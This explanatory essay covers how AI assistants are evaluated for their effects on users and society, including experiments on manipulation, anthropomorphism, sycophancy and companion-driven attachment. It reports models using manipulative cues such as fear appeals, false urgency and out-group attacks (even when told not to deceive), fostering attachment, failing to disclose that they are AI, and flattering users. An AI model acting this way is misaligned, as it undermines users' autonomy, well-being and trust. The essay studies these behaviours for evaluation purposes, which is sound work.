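# Evaluating AI assistants by their effects on users and society

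## What do tests of a model alone miss?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks that people give it in ordinary language. Developers, regulators and outside researchers evaluate these systems by measuring what they can do, how reliably they do it, and what effects they have on people and the world. Most of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Running a benchmark requires a model and some computing time, but no users. The result is a score for the model's outputs, which a developer can compare with last month's score or a competitor's.

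A benchmark score doesn't show whether people who talk to an assistant every day pick up false beliefs from it, rely on it for decisions or grow attached to it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length paper from Google DeepMind and outside co-authors, treats this omission as a general weakness in how the field tests its products. The paper defines an advanced assistant, roughly, as a system with enough autonomy to plan and carry out tasks across one or more domains, within broad limits set by the user's instructions. Its examples include personal planners, tutors, relationship counsellors and digital companions.

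Most of the paper is about the possible benefits of such systems and their risks, such as manipulation, loss of privacy, misplaced trust, misinformation, lost jobs, and carbon emissions. Chapter 19, by Laura Weidinger and nine colleagues, is about how to measure these effects. They conclude that evaluations for most of them either did not exist or were too narrow to cover the concern.

### Turning a concern into a measurement

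An evaluation has three steps. First, the evaluator chooses a target, such as a risk of harm. Next, the evaluator operationalises the target, which means turning it into something observable. Finally, the evaluator judges the result against a threshold or an aim.

An evaluator studying misinformation could count how often the assistant's statements are false, test how often users believe the false ones, or track how far falsehoods spread as more people adopt assistants. Each is a reasonable interpretation of "misinformation", and an assistant could do well on one and badly on another.

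Value judgements enter at every step. Choosing a target means deciding which harm deserves attention first. Turning it into a test means deciding which mistakes matter. A test for misleading answers can flag many innocent statements or miss some harmful ones, and no fact about the model settles which error is worse. The threshold is the most obvious case, since "safe enough" is a judgement about acceptable risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), the earlier paper that supplied the chapter's framework, points out that the same rate of factual error may be tolerable in a creative-writing tool and unacceptable in a news product. Weidinger and colleagues want such thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups or deliberation that includes the people affected.

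A test can also fail to measure the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity, and many AI tests have had this problem. Weidinger and colleagues describe a measure of harmful stereotyping that checked which pairs of words a language model associated. Some of the pairs were stereotypes, but others were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score for making harmless associations.

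Developers also use tests for purposes they weren't designed for. Winogender and WinoBias began as benchmarks for a narrow task, working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Because they record how a model links gender with occupation, developers adopted them as general tests of social bias. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found that even researchers who wrote new tests for image generators defined bias as the association of gender with occupation. Such tests don't measure bias about age, religion or disability.

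Adding benchmarks helps only somewhat. A model may score high on one and low on another meant to measure the same thing, and averaging the scores makes the result harder to interpret. Gabriel and colleagues also doubt the value of giving assistants psychological tests designed for humans, such as tests of empathy or of the ability to infer what others think. Those tests rest on assumptions about human minds that may not hold for software, and the training data may have included the answers.

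### Context decides what is dangerous

Even a valid test of a model's outputs doesn't establish whether those outputs hurt anyone. Weidinger and colleagues address this gap with ideas from safety engineering. Older methods in that field came from industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. Engineers listed the ways each component or step could fail and combined those assessments to judge the safety of the whole system. This works badly where people and software interact freely. The engineer Nancy Leveson and others developed the alternative, system safety, in which engineers look for hazards in the interactions between a system's parts, including the people. On this view, nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing who uses it and for what.

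Applied to AI, the idea gives three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more context:

- **Capability** evaluation tests the system or its components, such as its outputs or its training data.
- **Human-interaction** evaluation studies people using the system: whether it works for them, for whom it works less well, and what it does to them.
- **Systemic-impact** evaluation looks at the larger structures around the system, such as labour markets, public institutions and the natural environment.

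Misinformation shows how the capability and human-interaction layers differ. At the capability layer, the evaluator measures how often the assistant produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone also depends on who is asking, what they already know, and whether the product labels synthetic content. So at the human-interaction layer, the evaluator measures whether users believe the false statements.

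Suppose assistant A makes a false statement in 10 of every 100 answers, and its users, who have learned to distrust it, believe one in five of those statements. Assistant B makes a false statement in only 4 of every 100 answers, but it sounds authoritative, and its users believe four in five. Per 100 answers, A's users end up with 2 false beliefs and B's users with 3.2. B would rank as safer on a capability test, which counts false statements, but A would rank as safer in a study of users, which counts the false beliefs they form.

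Neither counting a model's false statements nor asking users what they believed after a chat shows what happens to public information. Weidinger and colleagues cite an AI-generated image that circulated on Twitter and led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly dropped. How far such a falsehood spreads depends on what people expect of shared information and on whether fact-checkers and other trusted institutions respond. Fakes can also cause systemic harm without anyone believing them, because people who know that convincing fakes exist can dismiss real footage, such as evidence of a human rights violation, as synthetic.

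Weidinger and colleagues argue that the layers are not stages, so work on the model, the product or society can start at any time. Before a system exists, economists can study the effects of comparable technologies and psychologists can study why people trust machines. Timing matters because of a dilemma they take from David Collingridge: a technology is easiest to change early, when evaluators know least about it, and becomes harder to change as they learn more.

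The boundaries are gradual too. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, is a capability test if the evaluator records whether they succeed, but it starts to measure human interaction if the evaluator records how much trouble a person has in getting harmful help. Findings at one layer can also give clues about another. For example, energy use per answer is a property of the system that gives an early indication of environmental damage, but the damage itself depends on the local power grid and on where the data centre gets its cooling water.

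A study can involve people without being a human-interaction evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how far AI helps people do harm, notes that most evaluations with human data use people as outside graders. Google, for example, had experts grade whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the evaluation did not measure what a person could do with the answers. Weidinger and colleagues also classify this kind of grading as capability evaluation.

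### Two ways of comparing people

Evaluators cannot check a change in someone's mood or opinions against an answer key, as they can with answers on a factual benchmark. Instead, they usually compare people who used the assistant with people who did not, and the reliability of that comparison depends on how people ended up in each group.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, temperament, loneliness and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the assistant. In an observational study, people choose for themselves how much to use the assistant. If heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may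 have sought it out. Statistical adjustment can help separate these explanations, but it can only account for differences that somebody recorded.

The weakness of trials is that they are artificial. Participants use an assistant because a researcher asked them to, often for a set task. Weidinger and colleagues therefore see a place for both experiments to isolate mechanisms and passive monitoring of deployed systems to show what people actually do. Some effects appear only after long or frequent use, so either kind of study may need to follow people over time.

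### The survey of 2023

In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues tried to count how much of this work existed. The co-authors and their reviewers assembled every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a paper or online report if it contained an evaluation that someone had applied to a generative AI system. An evaluation could be either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as a user study. The team then coded each entry by the kind of output it tested (text, image, audio, video or a mixture), the risk it addressed, and its layer.

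They found three gaps. The coverage gap was that several known risks had few evaluations or none, especially risks to human autonomy, risks from leaked or hazardous information, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even where there were many evaluations, their scope was narrow. The survey contained 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 60 of those covered only text, and 17% of the 83 looked at how binary gender is associated with occupation. The multimodal gap was a shortage of evaluations for anything other than text. Text accounted for 75% of all the evaluations, while only four covered audio and they found none for video.

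The context gap, which is the scarcity of human-interaction and systemic-impact evaluations, matters most here. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for general readers, reports that 85.6% of evaluations were capability evaluations and that the other two layers together made up about 14%.

A percentage has a weak basis if it comes from a list of evaluations that one group of researchers happens to know. Rauh and colleagues improved on this in a follow-up. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documentation, traced citations, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, with the same three gaps. Studies of people and of society were rare overall, but more common for harms to human autonomy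 and for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

These counts give equal weight to a benchmark that took a few weeks to build and a field study that took two years, so the shares describe how many tools were available and are a poor measure of how much anyone had learned. The search covered only English-language publications. The entry rule also excluded methods that nobody had yet tried on generative AI, which left out a good deal of older research on how people respond to machines. The imbalance remains despite these limits, but 14% is best taken as a rough description of the tools AI researchers had in late 2023.

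Rauh and colleagues offer some reasons for the imbalance. AI developers are familiar with benchmarks and like them. Companies publish capability results when they launch a model, and many of the entries came from those launches. Outsiders can usually query a commercial model but cannot see its training data or filters, so they test its output.

### Why manipulation and attachment were hard to test

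The gap was a particular problem for assistants because many concerns about them involve a relationship with a user. Gabriel and colleagues single out manipulation and inappropriate relationships as areas where adequate evaluations were scarce or missing. Research was further along in some other areas, such as how coding assistants affect work and how automatic writing suggestions affect communication and the opinions people form.

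Manipulation, well-being and "an appropriate relationship" are hard to measure partly because they are latent constructs, meaning that nobody can observe them directly and any single measurement captures only part of them. An evaluator can ask users how happy they feel after a conversation, but trust and attachment build slowly, so their answers may be different months later.

When evaluators have no better measure of an outcome, they can use a proxy measure, an easier measurement that stands in for it. For anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a machine, they can check whether a model claims to have preferences, opinions or a family history. This check is a sensible early warning, but it does not show that any user believed the claim or acted differently because of it.

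Some of these risks also can't be assessed from single outputs. A warm reply to a lonely user looks harmless in a transcript, and it may be harmless. Any harm would come from hundreds of such replies and from what the user stops doing in the meantime. Researchers call this an interaction harm, meaning one that arises through a person's exchanges with a system and may not be visible in any one of them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that existing tests handle such harms poorly because the tests are static, assume that every user has the same experience, and have limited construct validity.

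The remaining obstacle was practical, since a study of users needs participants, time, a working interface, experiment designers, and an ethics review suited to the research. Gabriel and colleagues observe that AI developers may lack some of these. They suggest that the user-testing teams most companies with consumer products already have could study ethical questions as well as convenience. But a company may not want its own testers to look for emotional dependence on a product it sells, which is a harder problem that better staffing would not solve.

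### Harms that evaluation will not catch

Gabriel and colleagues think evaluation would still be incomplete with the missing layers filled in, because people use general-purpose assistants in ways nobody planned. Someone may become emotionally attached to an assistant built for office work, or ask one to help commit a crime. Evaluators can prepare by writing out hypothetical uses step by step and testing the riskiest first, such as medical and legal advice. But this covers only the uses they imagine, and their backgrounds influence which ones come to mind.

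Other harms are hard to measure even when people suspect them. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media and teenage eating disorders, a link that people suspected long before there was evidence for it. When an effect is small for each person and its cause is poorly understood, an evaluation designed to detect it may still miss it, so a null result is only weak evidence that the harm is absent.

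Measuring an assistant's effects can itself cause problems. Better indicators of a user's well-being generally require knowing more about the user, which conflicts with privacy. Checking whether an assistant works equally well for different groups may mean recording ethnicity or sexual orientation, and sorting people into fixed categories that do not fit them. Taking part in a study takes time and effort, and this burden can fall disproportionately on the groups most exposed to harm. Some communities may prefer not to be studied if inclusion amounts to surveillance.

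Gabriel and colleagues recommend measures that operate after release to address what evaluation misses. One is a public log of accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems. They also recommend a way for people who have been harmed to seek recourse, and systems flexible enough for a developer to patch a fault or withdraw part of the product. These measures work best for sudden, recognisable failures. An incident log relies on somebody noticing an incident, and a person who has slowly come to depend on an assistant may have nothing specific to report.

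## How can an assistant's effect on a user be measured?

Researchers have three main ways to study an assistant's effect on its users. In a behavioural experiment, they place people in controlled conditions and measure how their beliefs or actions change. In user research, they look at how people use a particular product or feature, which may differ from what its designers intended. They can also monitor real use, for example by analysing chat logs and surveying the same users.

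Cost and other practical obstacles kept such studies of assistants rare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that companies' user-testing teams take them on, and it gives product developers a special responsibility for this kind of evaluation. For example, a cloud provider that offers a model for answering questions in education should test it against the ways people are likely to use it. Another company that adapts the model for students should then test it again in that setting. Outside evaluators may need new infrastructure to get safe access to a model before its release.

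A user-testing team would still have to decide what to look for, and the usual safety tests offer limited guidance.

### Why harmless replies can add up to harm

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Lujain Ibrahim and four co-authors make three criticisms of static tests, which score a model's isolated replies to prompts. The most basic is that these tests cover a single turn, while people use assistants in long exchanges.

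Some harm is cumulative. Suppose a user tells an assistant about an argument with a friend, and the assistant replies that the user's anger is understandable. That reply is kind and probably true. But if the assistant says this about every argument for months and never suggests hearing the other person's side, the user may drift away from people who would have disagreed with them. Other behaviour appears only after several turns, so testing only opening replies will miss it.

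Static tests also treat users as interchangeable. Researchers write one set of prompts, but real users differ in expertise, state of mind, and whether they treat the assistant as a friend or a tool. Experiments have found that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user appears to be, and that they respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

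Static tests measure an assistant's outputs rather than their effect on users. For example, software can detect manipulative language in a reply, but evaluators have to study the user to find out whether the language influenced them.

*Towards interactive evaluations* also offers three principles for designing better tests. Scenarios should reflect why people use an assistant and how they interact with it, since someone who hands over a whole task faces different risks from someone who chats with no particular aim. Evaluators should also write down the steps by which they think a model's behaviour affects a person, and take measurements along the way. To test whether a friendly tone makes people follow bad advice, they would vary the tone, then record how much users trust the assistant and whether they act on its advice. A questionnaire can measure trust, but evaluators have to observe what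 people do with the advice.

The remaining principle is to choose deliberately how people take part in the evaluation. Chat logs show real behaviour on a very large scale, but companies often keep them private. Controlled studies are better at establishing causes but cost more. Simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they may not behave like real people.

### An experiment on manipulation

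*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applied much of this thinking to manipulation, one of the subjects that had lacked adequate tests. The paper distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

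An evaluator can measure manipulation in two ways. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Efficacy is how much talking to the model changes people's beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues measure both because they consider a manipulative attempt harmful even if it fails.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total. They ran one experiment for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

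Each participant first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported letting police use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then assigned participants at random to three conditions of roughly equal size:

- One group read static information cards.
- Another group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it.
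- The last group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. The information was one-sided in every condition, because the cards favoured one option and the model argued for one. Afterwards, participants marked their position again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if someone who initially disagreed with the favoured option crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

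They also asked participants to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two supplements and could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

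Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the policy experiments, among people who started on the other side, 232 of those who talked to the model with only a hidden goal changed sides and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. Of those who read cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the model and the cards did equally well. An odds ratio can sound larger than the underlying difference. Here, 46% of the first group changed sides and 31% of the second, so the first group's share was about one and a half times the second's.

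In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. A dagger marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

| Outcome, compared with cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
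| Flipped belief | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had the largest advantage over the cards in finance and the smallest in health. In health, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Participants in the health domain found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other domains did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

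The cards explain part of the pattern. In finance they strengthened the belief of only 17% of the people who could show that outcome, compared with 58% in health, perhaps because the health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group. When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened the belief of 49% of such people in finance and 59% in health. Its odds ratio in health was close to 1, even though it strengthened belief more often there than in finance, because an odds ratio of this kind depends on how persuasive the alternative was.

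Responses also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while 7 of the 12 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons pooled the conditions, they show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole exercise, but not that the model itself influenced people more in one country than in another. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from the UK or the US holds elsewhere.

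### Did the manipulative cues change minds?

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal, even though the researchers had told the latter not to deceive anyone.

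One version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but it was not clearly more persuasive. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates (propensity) does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works (efficacy), and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

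That advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that manipulative cues are ineffective. Efficacy here includes every change of mind, whatever its cause, and both versions of the model could offer facts and answer questions. If honest argument caused most of these changes, a few more appeals to fear would make little visible difference. The study had no condition in which a model argued openly and honestly for one side, so it can't separate the effect of the cues from the effect of conversation.

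The researchers could also have missed a small effect. On three of the four policy outcomes, the odds ratio was slightly higher with instructions to manipulate, and on the fourth it was the same. In health, those instructions made the model significantly better at changing beliefs on both measures, and in finance they did so on one. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their automated judge only on that subject. The study therefore can't show how propensity and efficacy were related in health or finance.

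The results for individual cues are even harder to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources were associated with more. Fear and guilt may make people resist. The model may also have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The low stakes also limit what these results show. The researchers had invented the civic groups, the funds and the supplements, and no donation or investment took place. Participants learned this only at the end, so their choices about the bonus probably felt real. It would be unethical to run an experiment that causes serious harm, so small sums are a reasonable substitute. But few people hold strong views about a fund they have just heard of. The finance and health results are therefore better evidence that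 a model can shift a weak preference than that it could talk someone out of a pension plan or a course of medicine.

Google reported earlier results from this method, an experiment on users, alongside the usual benchmarks when it released Gemini 3 Pro. These results appeared in the model card, the public document that describes the model and its tests, and in an accompanying safety report. The 2026 paper added the propensity results and the detailed breakdown by domain and country.

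### Can simulated users and automated judges replace people?

Few evaluators can recruit ten thousand people for every new model. It is cheaper to have one language model play the user and another judge the conversation. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues argued that responsible decisions could not be based on simulated participants. They said that human-interaction evaluation always requires people, and that methods for simulating them were still at an early stage.

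*Towards interactive evaluations* is more open to substitutes for experiments with people. Once such an experiment has shown that a particular model behaviour predicts an effect on users, evaluators can test for that behaviour alone as a proxy. They can also simulate users to study situations too risky for volunteers, such as a teenager discussing a mental health crisis. But simulated users tend to misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem more alike than they are.

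*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind, AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a model as human, such as claiming a body, describing feelings or building a relationship with the user. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. The conversations ranged from career advice to friendship. Three models, one of them also among the four tested, judged the replies for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. A word count measured the remaining behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns.

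All four models had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most common type of behaviour. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply. This is partly to be expected, because if a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of five replies, about four-fifths of its first appearances would come after the opening one. The figure therefore shows how much a single-turn test would miss, but not that longer conversations make the behaviour more likely. Better evidence for that is the finding that human-like replies were more likely to follow other human-like replies, although some topics may invite more of them.

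Ibrahim and colleagues then checked the test against people's perceptions. They randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People who talked to the more human-like version rated it 4 out of 5 on average for human-likeness, compared with 3.25 for the other. They were also more likely to describe it in language that fits a person. This makes AnthroBench a reasonable proxy for whether users see a model as human. The experiment did not measure dependence or misplaced trust, so it doesn't show that AnthroBench is a proxy for those. And because the two versions were deliberately made very different, it provides little evidence about whether users would notice the smaller differences between commercial models.

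Simulated users can change the behaviour that an evaluator is trying to measure. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with a language model in the participant's role, giving it different levels of expertise and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit instructions and 22.3% without, more than double the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from the real ones. They could also prompt the model more aggressively because no person would read its replies. Explicit instructions produced the higher rate with both real and simulated participants, so a simulation may be good enough to show which setting is worse. But the 22.3% figure greatly overstates how often real users would see manipulative cues without those instructions.

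Automated judges are also limited by people's disagreement about what counts as manipulation. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used matched expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of difficult cases, it matched raters without specialist training only 57% of the time. Experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15) than with those raters (-0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A better judge would not resolve such cases, because there is no agreed answer for it to match.

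A judge may also lack information about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Safe for Whom?* using general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. Professionals from the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debt, a chronic illness and little social support. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and a fourth model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first without a profile and then with one. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe), although the answers were identical. For clients with low vulnerability, it was between 5 and 6.

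Real users might avoid this problem by telling the assistant about themselves. To test that, Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts from the profile to each question. They chose either the facts professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, because nobody acted on the advice and the researchers did not formally validate the judge against human experts. The judge model may also mark down almost any answer after reading a list of someone's misfortunes.

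*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a code for assistants' social behaviour, drawn up with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, an assistant should not encourage people to think of it as human, deepen their emotional attachment, or keep them talking when this may be bad for them. The team then searched WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that led models to break the code. They kept 322 of these and added 647 that language models had rewritten from other real messages, which gave 3,147 checks.

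Of the 26 models the team tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, had failed 67.3%. More capable models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 outscore Grok 4.7 on an index of capabilities but failed 19.2% and 28.6% of the checks. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether a model discloses that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a person. The team selected messages that had already led some model to break the code, so these rates do not describe ordinary conversations.

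For a multi-turn version, Huang and colleagues used 229 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code and a later one broke it. The overall ranking of models was similar, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th. Because each user was writing to ChatGPT, the conversations cannot show how that person would have responded to a different model. Huang and colleagues therefore say that the behaviours they count are precursors of harm, and that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

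## What do studies lasting weeks or months show?

As Gabriel and colleagues warned, users' happiness after one conversation may not reveal effects that build over time. For example, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely in experiments lasting up to a week. Experiments that ran for several weeks have mostly not found this benefit, and in the largest of them, daily personal conversations with an AI made people lonelier.

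### A month with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

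Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Each mode had only about 330 people, so the trial could have missed small differences.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding is observational, because the trial randomised which version people got but not how much they used it. To find out what heavy use does, the researchers would have had to randomise the amount of use too.

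The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so researchers can use it to compare voice with text but not to measure the effect of using a chatbot at all. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of the work, reports that Fang and colleagues acknowledged this, and gives seasonal changes in mood as an example of what a control group would have ruled out. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, loneliness fell over the semester among people with the app, but also among people without it. The app's benefit was the difference between the two declines, which researchers couldn't have calculated from the app's users alone.

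A companion study by Phang and colleagues (2025) combined records of real ChatGPT use with surveys. According to the same summary, ChatGPT use was associated with less loneliness, but also with less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among people who used it longer. Here too, people chose how much to use ChatGPT.

### Adjusting how much a model seeks a relationship

Fang and colleagues varied the format of the conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the model's behaviour directly and by degrees, as a drug trial varies the dose.

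They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to compute the next word. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies had features such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The steered model uses *a* + λ*v*, where *a* is the activations, *v* is the vector and λ is a number the researchers choose. Setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 makes it strongly relationship-seeking, and −1 makes it cold and formal.

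A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to conversations about either emotional topics or UK policy, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Most results below compare the two relationship-seeking settings (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding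 ones (−0.5 and −1).

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the reserved models on a 100-point scale. By session 20, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the reserved models rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

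Attachment showed a different pattern. Each week, participants rated their sadness that their conversations had ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This distress averaged 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, and the gap grew over the month. People who had used the relationship-seeking models were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They felt more understood by the model than the other group did, but this feeling declined from week to week.

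Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also study in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of this pattern because those participants' separation distress rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern.

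Calling this dependence would be premature. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when all participants were about to lose access, and people can be a little sad about the end of a month-long routine without depending on it. The researchers also included a behavioural test of attachment, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% did, but the rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. It was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models and also raised at the coldest setting.

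Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to mental or social health over four weeks. They combined standard questionnaires into two scores and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect of the model's style within a month.

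These results provide less evidence about whether talking to an AI at all benefits people, because everyone in the main trial did so. The nearest comparison is with people who had only one session. Those who discussed emotional topics every day ended the month with about the same emotional health as the single-session group, and those who discussed policy did slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so other differences between the groups may explain these results.

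### Training on first impressions

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of single interactions. Suppose a company asks users to rate a warm version of its assistant and a reserved one. If they responded as Kirk and colleagues' participants did, they would rate the warm version 11 points higher on the first day but only 4 points higher after a month of use. Training on the first-day ratings would reward warmth nearly three times as much as training on the later ones.

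Waiting a month would reduce this bias but not remove the incentive, because the warm version would still score higher. Ratings of enjoyment also don't measure separation distress or well-being, however late the company collects them. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, so a developer who tuned a model to be as likeable as possible could also make it the hardest to leave. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so this is a prediction about such training. But it gives developers a good reason to measure attachment and well-being separately, and to ask whether an assistant was useful as well as pleasant.

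Even measuring mood over several weeks may miss harm to users' social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment on personal advice from sycophantic AI, which tends to flatter users and agree with them. Its users became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, but their mood was no different from that of people who had talked to a neutral or challenging AI. Letting users choose between the three did not reduce their preference for sycophantic AI.

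### Does daily conversation make people lonelier?

A trial in France included the control group that Fang and colleagues lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, about half in each group.

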